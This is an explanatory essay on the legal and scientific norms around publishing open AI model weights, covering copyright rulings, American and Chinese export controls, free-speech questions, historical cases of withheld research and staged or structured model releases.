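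The facts were different, and both courts could be right about the models they considered. A model may memorise a song that appears on thousands of web pages but keep nothing recognisable of a photograph it saw once. Stability AI had also published its model's weights, while OpenAI only hosted the model in the Munich case. The Munich court found copies in the weights, but it therefore didn't have to decide what would follow if a developer published them. On its reasoning, the developer would probably be distributing the lyrics.

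The Munich judgment isn't final. OpenAI said it would appeal, and Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that the case could reach the EU's Court of Justice, whose answer would bind courts in every member state. A higher English court could also disagree with the High Court. American law is unsettled too. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), authors sued over the training of Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public. They lost largely because they hadn't shown that Llama harmed the market for their books, and Taylor Wessing points out that the judge never analysed whether the weights were copies.

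If the Munich reasoning survives, an open developer would have trouble complying. The court accepted that developers can't easily remove a work from a trained model, but still expected them to prevent further infringement. Bird & Bird suggests filtering outputs, buying licences or retraining later versions. Filters and retrained versions wouldn't change the copies people already have, and a licence would have to cover worldwide distribution. Websites that offer the model for download might also be liable.

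### Why do developers publish weights but keep the data?

Whether weights contain copies is disputed, but a training dataset full of books plainly does. Publishing the dataset distributes those books and lets every author whose work is in it see that they may have a claim. An author who has only the weights must look for evidence by prompting the model to reproduce a passage, which may fail even if the developer copied the book.

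A developer worried about copyright therefore has good reason to publish its weights and keep its data secret, as nearly all open developers do. It is hard to say how much of this secrecy is due to copyright, since a good dataset is also a valuable trade secret and may contain personal information. But copyright law does discourage developers from disclosing their data, the disclosure that would help scientists most and add least to the risk of misuse.

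In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) argues that openness shouldn't excuse infringement. He was a lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI, one of the few developers that publish their training data. He would protect only research by nonprofits whose main purpose is science. These nonprofits would have to forbid commercial use, require others to share adapted versions on the same terms, and give access only to verified researchers at nonprofits.

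This would remove some of the legal risk for scientists who want to share data with each other. It wouldn't protect open release, since the public couldn't download anything. A developer that used such a licence would also lose its open-source exemptions under the EU's AI Act.

### How do American export controls treat published models?

Export controls require a government licence to send certain sensitive items abroad. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system for civilian technology with possible military uses.

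These rules generally don't apply to technology or software that is already published, meaning available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting a file on a public website usually counts as publishing it. The exemption makes sense for textbooks and scientific papers, since requiring a licence can't stop foreigners from reading what is already in a library.

In January 2025 the Biden administration created the first American export control on model weights, in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay critical of the policy, notes that the rule exempted any model whose weights were public. BIS reasoned that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones, and that for now the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks.

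The rule also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open one. If Meta had published a model more capable than a rival's closed model, the rival could have exported that model's weights without a licence too. This exemption put the idea of marginal risk into law, so each powerful open release could shrink the list of controlled models.

BIS never enforced the rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop it. That August, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, publicly opposed export controls on open-weight models, as Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reported. BIS repealed the rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The law firm Holland & Knight confirms in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) that the control on weights is no longer in force.

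### What can export controls still reach?

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work once weights are public, but "only at the right chokepoints". Computing power is an obvious one. The November rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to data centres that will supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, even if the centres are outside China. This could slow the training of new open models, but it can't recall weights that are already public.

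The government can also restrict a model that its developer still hosts. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner, inside or outside the United States, access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions.

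The order may have been unlawful. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued, arguing that the government exceeded its powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). It is unclear whether letting someone use a model over the internet counts as an export, since the weights never leave the developer's servers.

An essay in Lawfare points out that Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 the day after the order. So for more than two weeks, a foreign company could download a strong Chinese model but couldn't use Anthropic's best ones. If Anthropic had already published its weights, the government couldn't have cut off access to those models.

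### Would the Entity List stop Americans from using Chinese models?

In July 2026 the White House was reportedly considering putting Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that Americans can't export controlled items to without a licence. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) describes such a listing as effectively cutting off American access to their models. Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies urged the government not to restrict open models.

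The list is poorly suited to this purpose. It restricts what Americans send to a listed company, and someone who downloads a public file sends the company almost nothing. The Commerce Department listed Z.ai (then usually called Zhipu) in January 2025, yet Hugging Face later used one of its models to investigate a security breach. Listing more laboratories would make it harder for them to buy American chips and software. It might also deter cautious American firms from using their models, particularly firms that want to send the developer technical improvements or get help from its engineers.

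An outright ban on using the models would be more direct but hard to define. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how it would apply to an American company that already runs a Chinese model on its own servers, or to a version that an American start-up has improved. Companies would have to trace the ancestry of each model they use if the ban covered every descendant of a Chinese model, but they could evade a ban on only the originals with a little fine-tuning.

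### Would China stop its own laboratories from publishing?

China may also restrict these models from its side. On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list. Shivam, in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that 23 of them relate to AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporters would need a licence for a large model's weights and other core technology if the model met any one of three tests:

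- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, meaning individual weights.
- It is among the world's leading models, roughly the top ten on a public ranking.

No Chinese model released by 20 October is thought to have met the first test. The largest training runs used about a fifth of the amount it requires. But four models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, met the second test. The third is loosely worded and could cover many more, because a model might qualify by ranking highly on a single measure, such as safety or the number of requests it handles.

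The draft exempts technology already made public through open weights or scientific papers. It also does not cover access through websites and APIs, so a foreign customer could keep using a hosted Chinese model. The American government did nearly the reverse to Anthropic in June, when it restricted a hosted service but not published weights.

The exemption clearly protects models already available for download, but less clearly protects publishing a new one. The Chinese government has said it would simplify licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that some new releases would still need permission. Exporters already have to register transfers of the listed technologies while the draft is under consideration. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to publishing a model.

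This gives laboratories a reason to publish powerful models before the rules become final. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, during the public consultation, though it might well have done so anyway. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke interprets the proposal as Beijing showing that it could cut off the supply of open models, without doing so yet.

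### Are weights speech?

An American law that required permission to publish weights would face a free speech challenge under the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people get official approval before they publish.

The best-known precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules treated encryption much like a weapon, and the State Department refused to let him publish the program or the paper describing it. Bernstein sued, and a federal appeals court ruled in his favour in 1999. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to express ideas to each other, as mathematicians use equations. The court expressed no opinion on whether object code, the translated version that a computer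 runs, is speech.

Many people in the technology industry overstate the case by summarising it as "code is speech". The appeals court withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government let Bernstein publish and the rehearing never happened. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) adds that the opinion showed only that code *can* be speech.

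Rozenshtein thinks model weights usually aren't speech. A programmer can read a short piece of source code and understand the idea behind it, but nobody can do this with billions of weights, and people download them to run the model. Researchers do learn from weights by analysing them with other software, but he doesn't think that is enough to make them speech. He borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who observed that the best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand one over for people to take apart, which doesn't make the padlock speech.

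A more recent case supports him. Defense Distributed, a company that publishes files for 3D-printed guns, challenged the New Jersey law, and in February 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against it in *Defense Distributed; Second Amendment Foundation, Inc. v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026). Judge Krause wrote that the First Amendment doesn't cover purely functional code, and that to decide whether code is speech, courts should look at what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates. The company lost because it hadn't given the court enough facts about its files to answer these questions.

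Weights would probably do badly on most of these points, since they resemble object code and people mainly use them to make a computer do something. A developer could argue that it also publishes weights for other researchers to study, perhaps alongside a paper. But the paper and the readable source code would have a much stronger claim to protection than the weights.

An essay in Lawfare argues, on the contrary, that language models should count as "pure speech" and receive the strongest protection because they are made from human expression and produce more of it. This seems more convincing for a model's answers than for the file of weights, since people read the answers. Even so, restricting the file could sometimes violate users' rights. Rozenshtein compares this to banning a video game, which the government couldn't do just because the game's object code isn't speech. But he notes that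 most people use AI models through hosted services, so they usually don't need the weights.

A ban on publishing weights might be lawful even if weights count as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a man posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but upheld the ban on distributing it, because the law was aimed at what the program did. A ban on publishing models that help people make pathogens might survive on the same grounds. A licence requirement for every large model would be harder to defend, since it would delay many releases that pose little danger.

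No American court has yet decided whether weights are speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections in case they are. In August, Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to hear the gun-file case, and the Court told New Jersey to respond, according to *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, September 2026). A decision on those files would probably influence how judges treat weights.

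### Is it legally safer to share with everyone than with a few?

Export controls can make full publication easier than careful sharing. An American developer might have wanted a biosecurity team in Beijing to test a new model before release. Under the January 2025 rule, it would have needed a licence to send the team the weights of a sufficiently large closed model. It would have needed no licence to post the same weights online, where anyone could download them, including would-be terrorists. China's draft could create a similar problem, because a laboratory would need a licence to share an unpublished model with a foreign partner, but not a public one.

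The usual justification for exempting published technology is that controlling it is pointless once everyone has it. That is a good reason to exempt models that are already published, but not to let a developer escape the controls by publishing a new one, because the government can still prevent a model from spreading before it is published.

Copyright, by contrast, favours sharing weights privately over publishing them, at least if weights contain copies, because sharing them with five laboratories makes far fewer copies than publication does. But a developer that has already decided to release its weights gains little by sharing them more narrowly if it expects no copyright claim and needs a licence for every private transfer abroad. A better export rule would make it easy to send weights to vetted testers and would require a review of the most dangerous models before publication. In the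 United States, the review requirement would be the part most likely to face a court challenge.

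## When have scientists held back dangerous results?

The law leaves most decisions about publication to scientists, and scientists nearly always publish. Whoever publishes a discovery first gets the credit, which leads to jobs and grants. Publication also lets other laboratories repeat the experiment and catch mistakes, and saves them from spending years rediscovering the result. Lew Kowarski, who studied nuclear fission in Paris in the 1930s, recalls in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *World War II* that he followed the work of a rival, Enrico Fermi, through scientific journals. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, add that openness helps the public monitor what scientists are doing.

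Scientists in several fields have held back results they thought were dangerous, or come under pressure to do so. A scientist who keeps a result secret gives up the credit for it, and the secrecy may achieve nothing if a rival publishes the same result a month later.

### Nuclear fission, 1939–1940

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began worrying about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, before anyone knew how to start one. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable and found scientific secrecy alien.

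In January 1939 Szilard learned that uranium atoms could split and asked Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the Paris group, that physicists might soon agree to stop publishing on fission and that he would send a cable if they did. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie about fission but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French published their finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons, which could keep a chain reaction going.

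Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review*. Szilard and another refugee, Edward Teller, then argued for secrecy. Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority's decision and asked the journal to delay publication. When the French paper appeared, he thought there was nothing left to hide. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published how many neutrons each split released, the number that would determine whether a chain reaction was possible.

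At the end of March Szilard's friends cabled Paris with a plan that would have protected scientists' credit. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Niels Bohr agreed to the plan, and two prominent British physicists promised support.

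Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he doubted that everyone would stick to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees with little standing at Columbia. If a rival published first, his group might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. He also expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany anyway. An American press release had wrongly reported that a Washington group had already made the French discovery. Like Fermi and Bohr, he thought a bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one at all.

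In April his group published an estimate of the number of neutrons. Weart concludes that this paper prompted official nuclear research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

American physicists adopted secrecy a year later. In the spring of 1940, physicists at Columbia withheld a measurement showing that carbon would work in a reactor. German scientists later got the same measurement wrong and chose a much scarcer material, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

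That June two physicists at Berkeley published a result without realising that it was relevant to building a bomb, and other scientists protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then asked journal editors to send all fission papers to a committee he chaired. The committee would approve the harmless papers and circulate the sensitive ones to a small group. Breit expected to publish those eventually, with their original dates. The editors agreed, and within weeks the committee controlled what American physicists published about fission. The government had no part in this. In April an admiral had told Szilard that physicists could censor themselves if they thought it necessary.

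The new plan protected credit in much the same way as the one Joliot-Curie had rejected. But by June 1940 the German army was defeating France, and Ernest Lawrence, Berkeley's leading physicist, wrote that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier. Breit also had an official position at the National Academy of Sciences, and he needed only American editors to cooperate, rather than competing laboratories in several countries.

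### Cryptography in the 1970s and 1980s

The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. In the 1970s, university researchers began inventing powerful codes. The NSA worried that foreign governments would adopt codes it couldn't break, or would discover weaknesses in the codes they already used. But American businesses needed good codes to protect themselves from fraud and sabotage, so secrecy could harm national security too.

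In 1977 an NSA employee, giving only his home address, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that presenting cryptography papers at its forthcoming symposium might break arms export law. The NSA's director later denied that the agency had tried to suppress the research, and a Senate committee found that the employee had acted on his own. The institute went ahead with the symposium, but professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would provide legal support, and the government took no action.

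The following year the US patent office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, to keep his new encryption device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It withdrew the order that June after a public outcry.

The government could also use research grants to influence publication. In 1980 the NSA warned that publishing the results of projects proposed by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two inventors of the widely used RSA code, would seriously harm national security. The National Science Foundation funded both men anyway, but Adleman's grant required him to let officials review potentially secret results for up to 60 days before he published them.

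The NSA also asked Congress for a law limiting publication and didn't get one, according to The Encryption Compendium. A group of academics, university administrators and the NSA's top lawyer then recommended a voluntary system. Authors would send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal, and the agency would explain any changes it wanted as far as secrecy allowed. An author who objected could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals could still ignore the result. Davida was the only member of the group to vote against the plan. He thought it was too hard to separate basic research from directly useful knowledge, and feared that voluntary review would become compulsory.

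Wallerstein (1982) reports in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that the NSA had by then reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about only two, which it settled with the authors. This suggests that voluntary review did little harm to research, but it's hard to tell whether it did any good. The NSA still feared that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through. The law review article *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* judged that the voluntary system had failed and called for legislation.

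Wallerstein doubted that other fields could easily copy the system. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA was expert enough to judge their work. Published codes, including RSA, later became essential to online banking and shopping. The government and academics kept fighting over export rules into the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein brought his lawsuit.

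### Bird flu, 2011–2012

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but about half of those with confirmed infections have died. In 2011 two laboratories altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might spread between people. Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin submitted its paper to *Nature*.

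The US government had paid for both studies, and it asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review the papers. The board recommended that the journals publish the main findings but leave out details that would help someone misuse the work. The recommendation wasn't binding, but both journals held off publishing, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that the journals had agreed in principle to cut the details if the government created a way to give the full papers to scientists who needed them, which it never did.

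In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind. The pause lasted about a year. Meanwhile, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full.

The board reversed its position in March after reading revised papers and hearing confidential evidence. In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority concluded that the revised papers wouldn't help anyone do harm in the near term, because the altered viruses didn't seem to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. It also thought the results could help health officials look for dangerous changes in wild viruses, and that censoring the results could damage cooperation with countries where H5N1 was circulating.

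The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper. It voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions once he had clarified some scientific points. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could help someone do harm right away. They also doubted it would soon help health officials, who weren't equipped to detect a highly contagious strain before it spread.

The two sides disagreed mainly about the facts. The board's general rule was to publish unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a serious threat in the near future, or the danger was so great that no benefit could justify it.

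The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) accepted the board's advice in April. CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012) reports that the Dutch government was still using export-control law to stop Fouchier from submitting his revised paper. The government soon relented. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Nobody is known to have misused either paper, but this is only weak evidence that publishing them was wise, because biological attacks are rare anyway.

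### What does American policy forbid in 2026?

The board had also concluded that officials should look for such dangers early in a project, because they are much harder to deal with once a paper is ready to publish. American policy has since moved in this direction. On 20 July 2026 the United States Government (2026) banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a pathogen more dangerous in certain ways and could seriously harm society. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes this as the first explicit ban. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, thinks the ban covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

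If a project might fall into the banned category, independent reviewers must assess it before the government decides whether to fund it. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy doesn't ban privately funded research; doing so would require further legislation. It also doesn't generally ban purely computational work, such as designing a new biological agent with software. Journals only have to consider whether to review risky papers more strictly.

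Some scientists think the ban is too broad. The American Society for Microbiology argues that it will make the country less able to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks officials could apply the vague wording too loosely or too strictly. He is quoted in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, which adds that 40 projects suspended in 2025 will stay suspended for now. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective criteria for deciding what is banned.

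### Software flaws

People who find security flaws in software usually practise coordinated disclosure. They privately tell the software's maker, give it a deadline to produce a fix, and publish the flaw once the fix is out or the deadline has passed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, set a 90-day deadline when it began in 2014.

This custom grew out of a long argument. Many companies wanted researchers to keep flaws secret, but some then took months or years to fix them. Some researchers published flaws immediately, which put pressure on the companies but left users exposed. A deadline gives the company time to make a patch and a reason to hurry.

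Suppose ten criminal groups already know about a flaw in a million computers. A rough measure of the danger is the number of groups multiplied by the number of vulnerable computers. Publishing the flaw would let 100 groups use it, but a patch would protect 95% of the computers.

| What the researcher does | Groups that know | Vulnerable computers | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent, and the company does nothing | 10 | 1,000,000 | 10 million |
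| Publishes at once | 100 | 1,000,000 | 100 million |
| Publishes after most users have the patch | 100 | 50,000 | 5 million |

Publishing a software vulnerability immediately makes the danger ten times greater, while publishing it after the patch halves the danger. That reduction depends on users installing the patch quickly, because attackers can study a patch to work out what it fixes. AI makes this easier, as GLM-5.3 showed with Firefox.

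### When does publication help defenders more than attackers?

In 2019, OpenAI delayed the release of its language model GPT-2, and people on both sides of the debate that followed borrowed ideas from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe then developed a framework for deciding whether publishing a result would increase or reduce misuse.

Publishing a dangerous result helps attackers most if they are skilled enough to use it but would not have discovered it themselves. It helps defenders more if they didn't already know about the problem, and if a fix exists and can spread easily.

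| Question | Flaw in a web browser | Way to make a pathogen more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have found it anyway? | Quite likely, since there are many flaws to find | Less likely, since few people can make such discoveries |
| Who can use it? | Many people, once someone has written the attack | People with laboratory skills and equipment |
| Does a fix exist? | Usually, within weeks | Perhaps not, since some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against |
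| Can the fix spread? | Yes, often through automatic updates | Slowly, because someone has to make vaccines and give them to millions of people |

Coordinated disclosure would work badly for many pathogens. Immune systems can't be updated remotely like software, and 90 days is rarely long enough to develop a vaccine. When the deadline passed, the researcher would publish a dangerous method while almost everyone was still vulnerable. The need for laboratory skills would limit the number of attackers, but a single successful attack could be catastrophic.

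Secrecy would work just as badly for software. Criminals would still find flaws themselves, companies would have less reason to fix them, and users wouldn't know they urgently needed to update.

Publishing research on a pathogen can still reduce the danger if scientists can develop a treatment reasonably quickly, or if health officials can use the results to spot a dangerous strain. But researchers could often achieve much of this benefit by sharing the details privately with vaccine makers and health officials. The board that reviewed the H5N1 research wanted a system for sharing details this way but didn't have one.

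A publication norm that works in one field can fail in another, even when the two look similar. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He was following his own field's custom of publishing security flaws, but the only complete fix for this one was to replace the master-key system in every building that used one.

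The framework also helps explain the older cases. Knowing how to build a nuclear bomb helps very little in defending against one, so Szilard had a strong argument for secrecy. A new encryption method, by contrast, is a defence for anyone with data to protect, and publishing it mainly hurts eavesdroppers, including the NSA.

Shevlane and Dafoe leave out the other benefits of openness, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so a result that helps attackers more than defenders may still be worth publishing. They also say researchers should ask what decision they would want everyone in the field to make, rather than excuse publication because someone else will soon publish the same thing. This is stricter than a test based on marginal risk.

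Joliot-Curie reasonably feared that others would publish first, but if every laboratory acts on that fear, nobody holds anything back. If only one laboratory withholds its results, it may lose the credit without making anyone safer. Breit's committee solved this problem for American physicists, who could hold back their papers knowing that the journals would hold back their rivals' papers too.

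## Do the norms of scientific publication apply to model weights?

AI researchers adopted the scientific habit of publishing nearly everything. Until 2019, laboratories that built a good language model usually posted the paper and the code, and often the weights too. Few people worried about this, because the models weren't much use to criminals.

### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. The company feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media with abuse. It had trained four versions, and it published the smallest first and the others over the next nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains this plan.

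| Date | Size of model | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million weights | A paper on all four versions |
| May 2019 | 355 million | Sample text from all four, for research on detection and bias |
| August 2019 | 774 million | A first report on misuse and other effects |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | An updated report |

Larger versions generally wrote better, so OpenAI could learn about the risks from a weak model before releasing a stronger one. Between releases, its staff watched online forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. They also arranged for four research groups to study the model, under agreements that barred commercial use.

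OpenAI found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but nobody building anything to do so. It thought publicity around its announcement of the model had prompted the discussion. The people involved had little technical knowledge, and the discussion had declined by mid-May 2019. Researchers at Cornell University found that as the model got larger, further increases in size did less to help it fool readers.

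These findings reassured OpenAI, but they offer little evidence about skilled attackers. Intelligence agencies and organised criminals rarely discuss their plans on public forums, and Solaiman and colleagues admitted they couldn't rule out misuse by such groups. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

Other people could also cut the delay short. In August 2019, three months before OpenAI released the largest GPT-2, two researchers at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also planned to publish a copy, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. His restraint made little difference once the Brown model was out. Before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI hadn't known whether or how soon other laboratories would publish something similar. Afterwards, it mostly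 couldn't find out how far attempts to copy the model had got, because researchers keep unpublished work private.

Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger. Anima Anandkumar, then at Nvidia, accused it of hyping its work, spreading fear and making the results harder to reproduce. The critics were right that GPT-2 wasn't very dangerous, but OpenAI couldn't be sure of this beforehand, and waiting nine months as a precaution had fairly minor downsides. The stronger complaint is that OpenAI alone decided which outsiders could study the larger versions during the delay.

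*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford survey, suggested that a neutral "staged release board" should choose which researchers get early access to a model. If the developer chose, researchers might keep quiet about the model's faults for fear of being excluded next time.

### From staged release to structured access

In June 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, but did not release the weights. People had to apply to use it through an API, and OpenAI could turn them down or cut them off later. Toby Shevlane, who co-developed the offence-defence framework, named this approach "structured access" in 2022. He argued that a developer has to control both how people use a model and whether they can modify or copy it, because anyone who can modify the model can remove the limits on its use.

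Staged release delays publication, while structured access can continue indefinitely. Either can fail if the weights leak. In 2022 Stability AI hosted its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before publishing the weights, and someone leaked them 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week the weights were circulating publicly. Vetting researchers does little good if each of them gets a copy, since a single leak can make the weights public.

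*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* places releases on a scale from fully closed models, through staged, hosted, API and downloadable ones, to fully open ones. Irene Solaiman, who wrote it after leading OpenAI's report on GPT-2, noted that staged releases had no standard length. Z.ai allowed two weeks for GLM-5.3, but Solaiman wrote that serious research on a model's social effects can take anything from several weeks to years.

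The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and universities, turned ideas like these into advice. In 2021 it asked researchers to think about harmful consequences earlier in their projects, and asked conferences and journals to consider them when reviewing papers. In 2023 it issued voluntary guidance advising developers of frontier models to begin with staged or restricted release, and to consider publishing the weights only once they were confident they could manage the risks.

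### What scientists demanded from AlphaFold 3

Scientists have often pressed for more openness. In May 2024 Google DeepMind published a paper in *Nature* on AlphaFold 3, a model that helps with drug design by predicting the shapes of proteins and how they bind to other molecules. *Nature* normally expects authors to share the code behind their results, but it published this paper without any. Other scientists could use AlphaFold 3 only through a website, which limited how many predictions they could make each day and which molecules they could include.

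Hundreds of scientists signed a letter protesting that they could neither check the work properly nor build on it. One of the paper's reviewers, Roland Dunbrack, had asked for the code and never received it. *Nature*'s editors defended the exception, partly because they wanted companies to keep submitting their research for peer review. DeepMind released the code that November and let academics apply for the weights, for non-commercial use only. By then several companies had used the paper to build similar models.

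The protest got scientists much of what they wanted. But the rival models showed that withholding the weights of a well-described model may delay others by only a few months.

In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a nonprofit in California, released the weights, code and training data of Evo 2, a model that analyzes and generates DNA sequences. But it had excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from the training data, so that Evo 2 would be bad at designing such viruses. Other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by fine-tuning the model on viruses that infect people. Excluding the data still makes misuse harder, because an attacker has to find suitable data and know how to use it.

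### DeepSeek-R1 and peer review

DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and *Nature* published a paper on the model that September. Eight experts reviewed the paper, and DeepSeek added details about the model's training data and safety in response to their comments.

According to tech360.tv, R1 and an earlier DeepSeek model scored slightly better than average on six safety benchmarks, but R1 was "relatively unsafe" without its external filter. People who download R1 don't get that filter. The South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* reported in the same month that the company had also tested its models for more serious dangers, but that Chinese developers didn't announce such results.

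The reviewers obtained information that DeepSeek hadn't published with the weights, but they began their review after the weights were public, too late to influence the decision to release them. A journal can delay a paper, as *Science* and *Nature* did with the bird flu studies, but it can't delay the release of weights that a company posts before writing the paper.

### Is a weights file a scientific result?

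Supporters of open release often describe it as ordinary scientific practice because published weights help others check a result and build on it. But how much the weights help with checking depends on the claim being checked.

DeepSeek claimed that R1 was good at mathematics and that a particular training method had made it so. Anyone with enough computing power could test the first claim by running the model. The weights were much less help with the second, because DeepSeek hadn't published its training data or training code. Hugging Face started the Open-R1 project to rebuild what was missing. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave the company a score of zero for explaining how it acquired its data.

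Even developers of open models accept this limit. In November 2026, Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI jointly published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026). It lists reproducibility among the benefits of open weights, but concedes that nobody can repeat the training without the data and code.

Weights are far more useful for studying the finished model. Interpretability researchers try to work out which calculations inside a model produce its behaviour, so they need to see and alter those calculations. An ordinary API gives them only the model's answers. If researchers have their own copy, the model also won't change halfway through an experiment. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it was withdrawing Codex, a programming model that about a hundred research papers had relied on. OpenAI partly reversed the decision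 after researchers complained, but they couldn't have repeated those experiments if Codex had disappeared.

But a weights file is also a working tool, which a scientific paper usually isn't. The board that reviewed the bird flu research debated whether to publish two papers, and nobody proposed giving the virus itself to anyone who asked. A reader of Fouchier's paper would have needed a laboratory and a great deal of skill to make his virus, while someone who downloads a model already has all of its capabilities.

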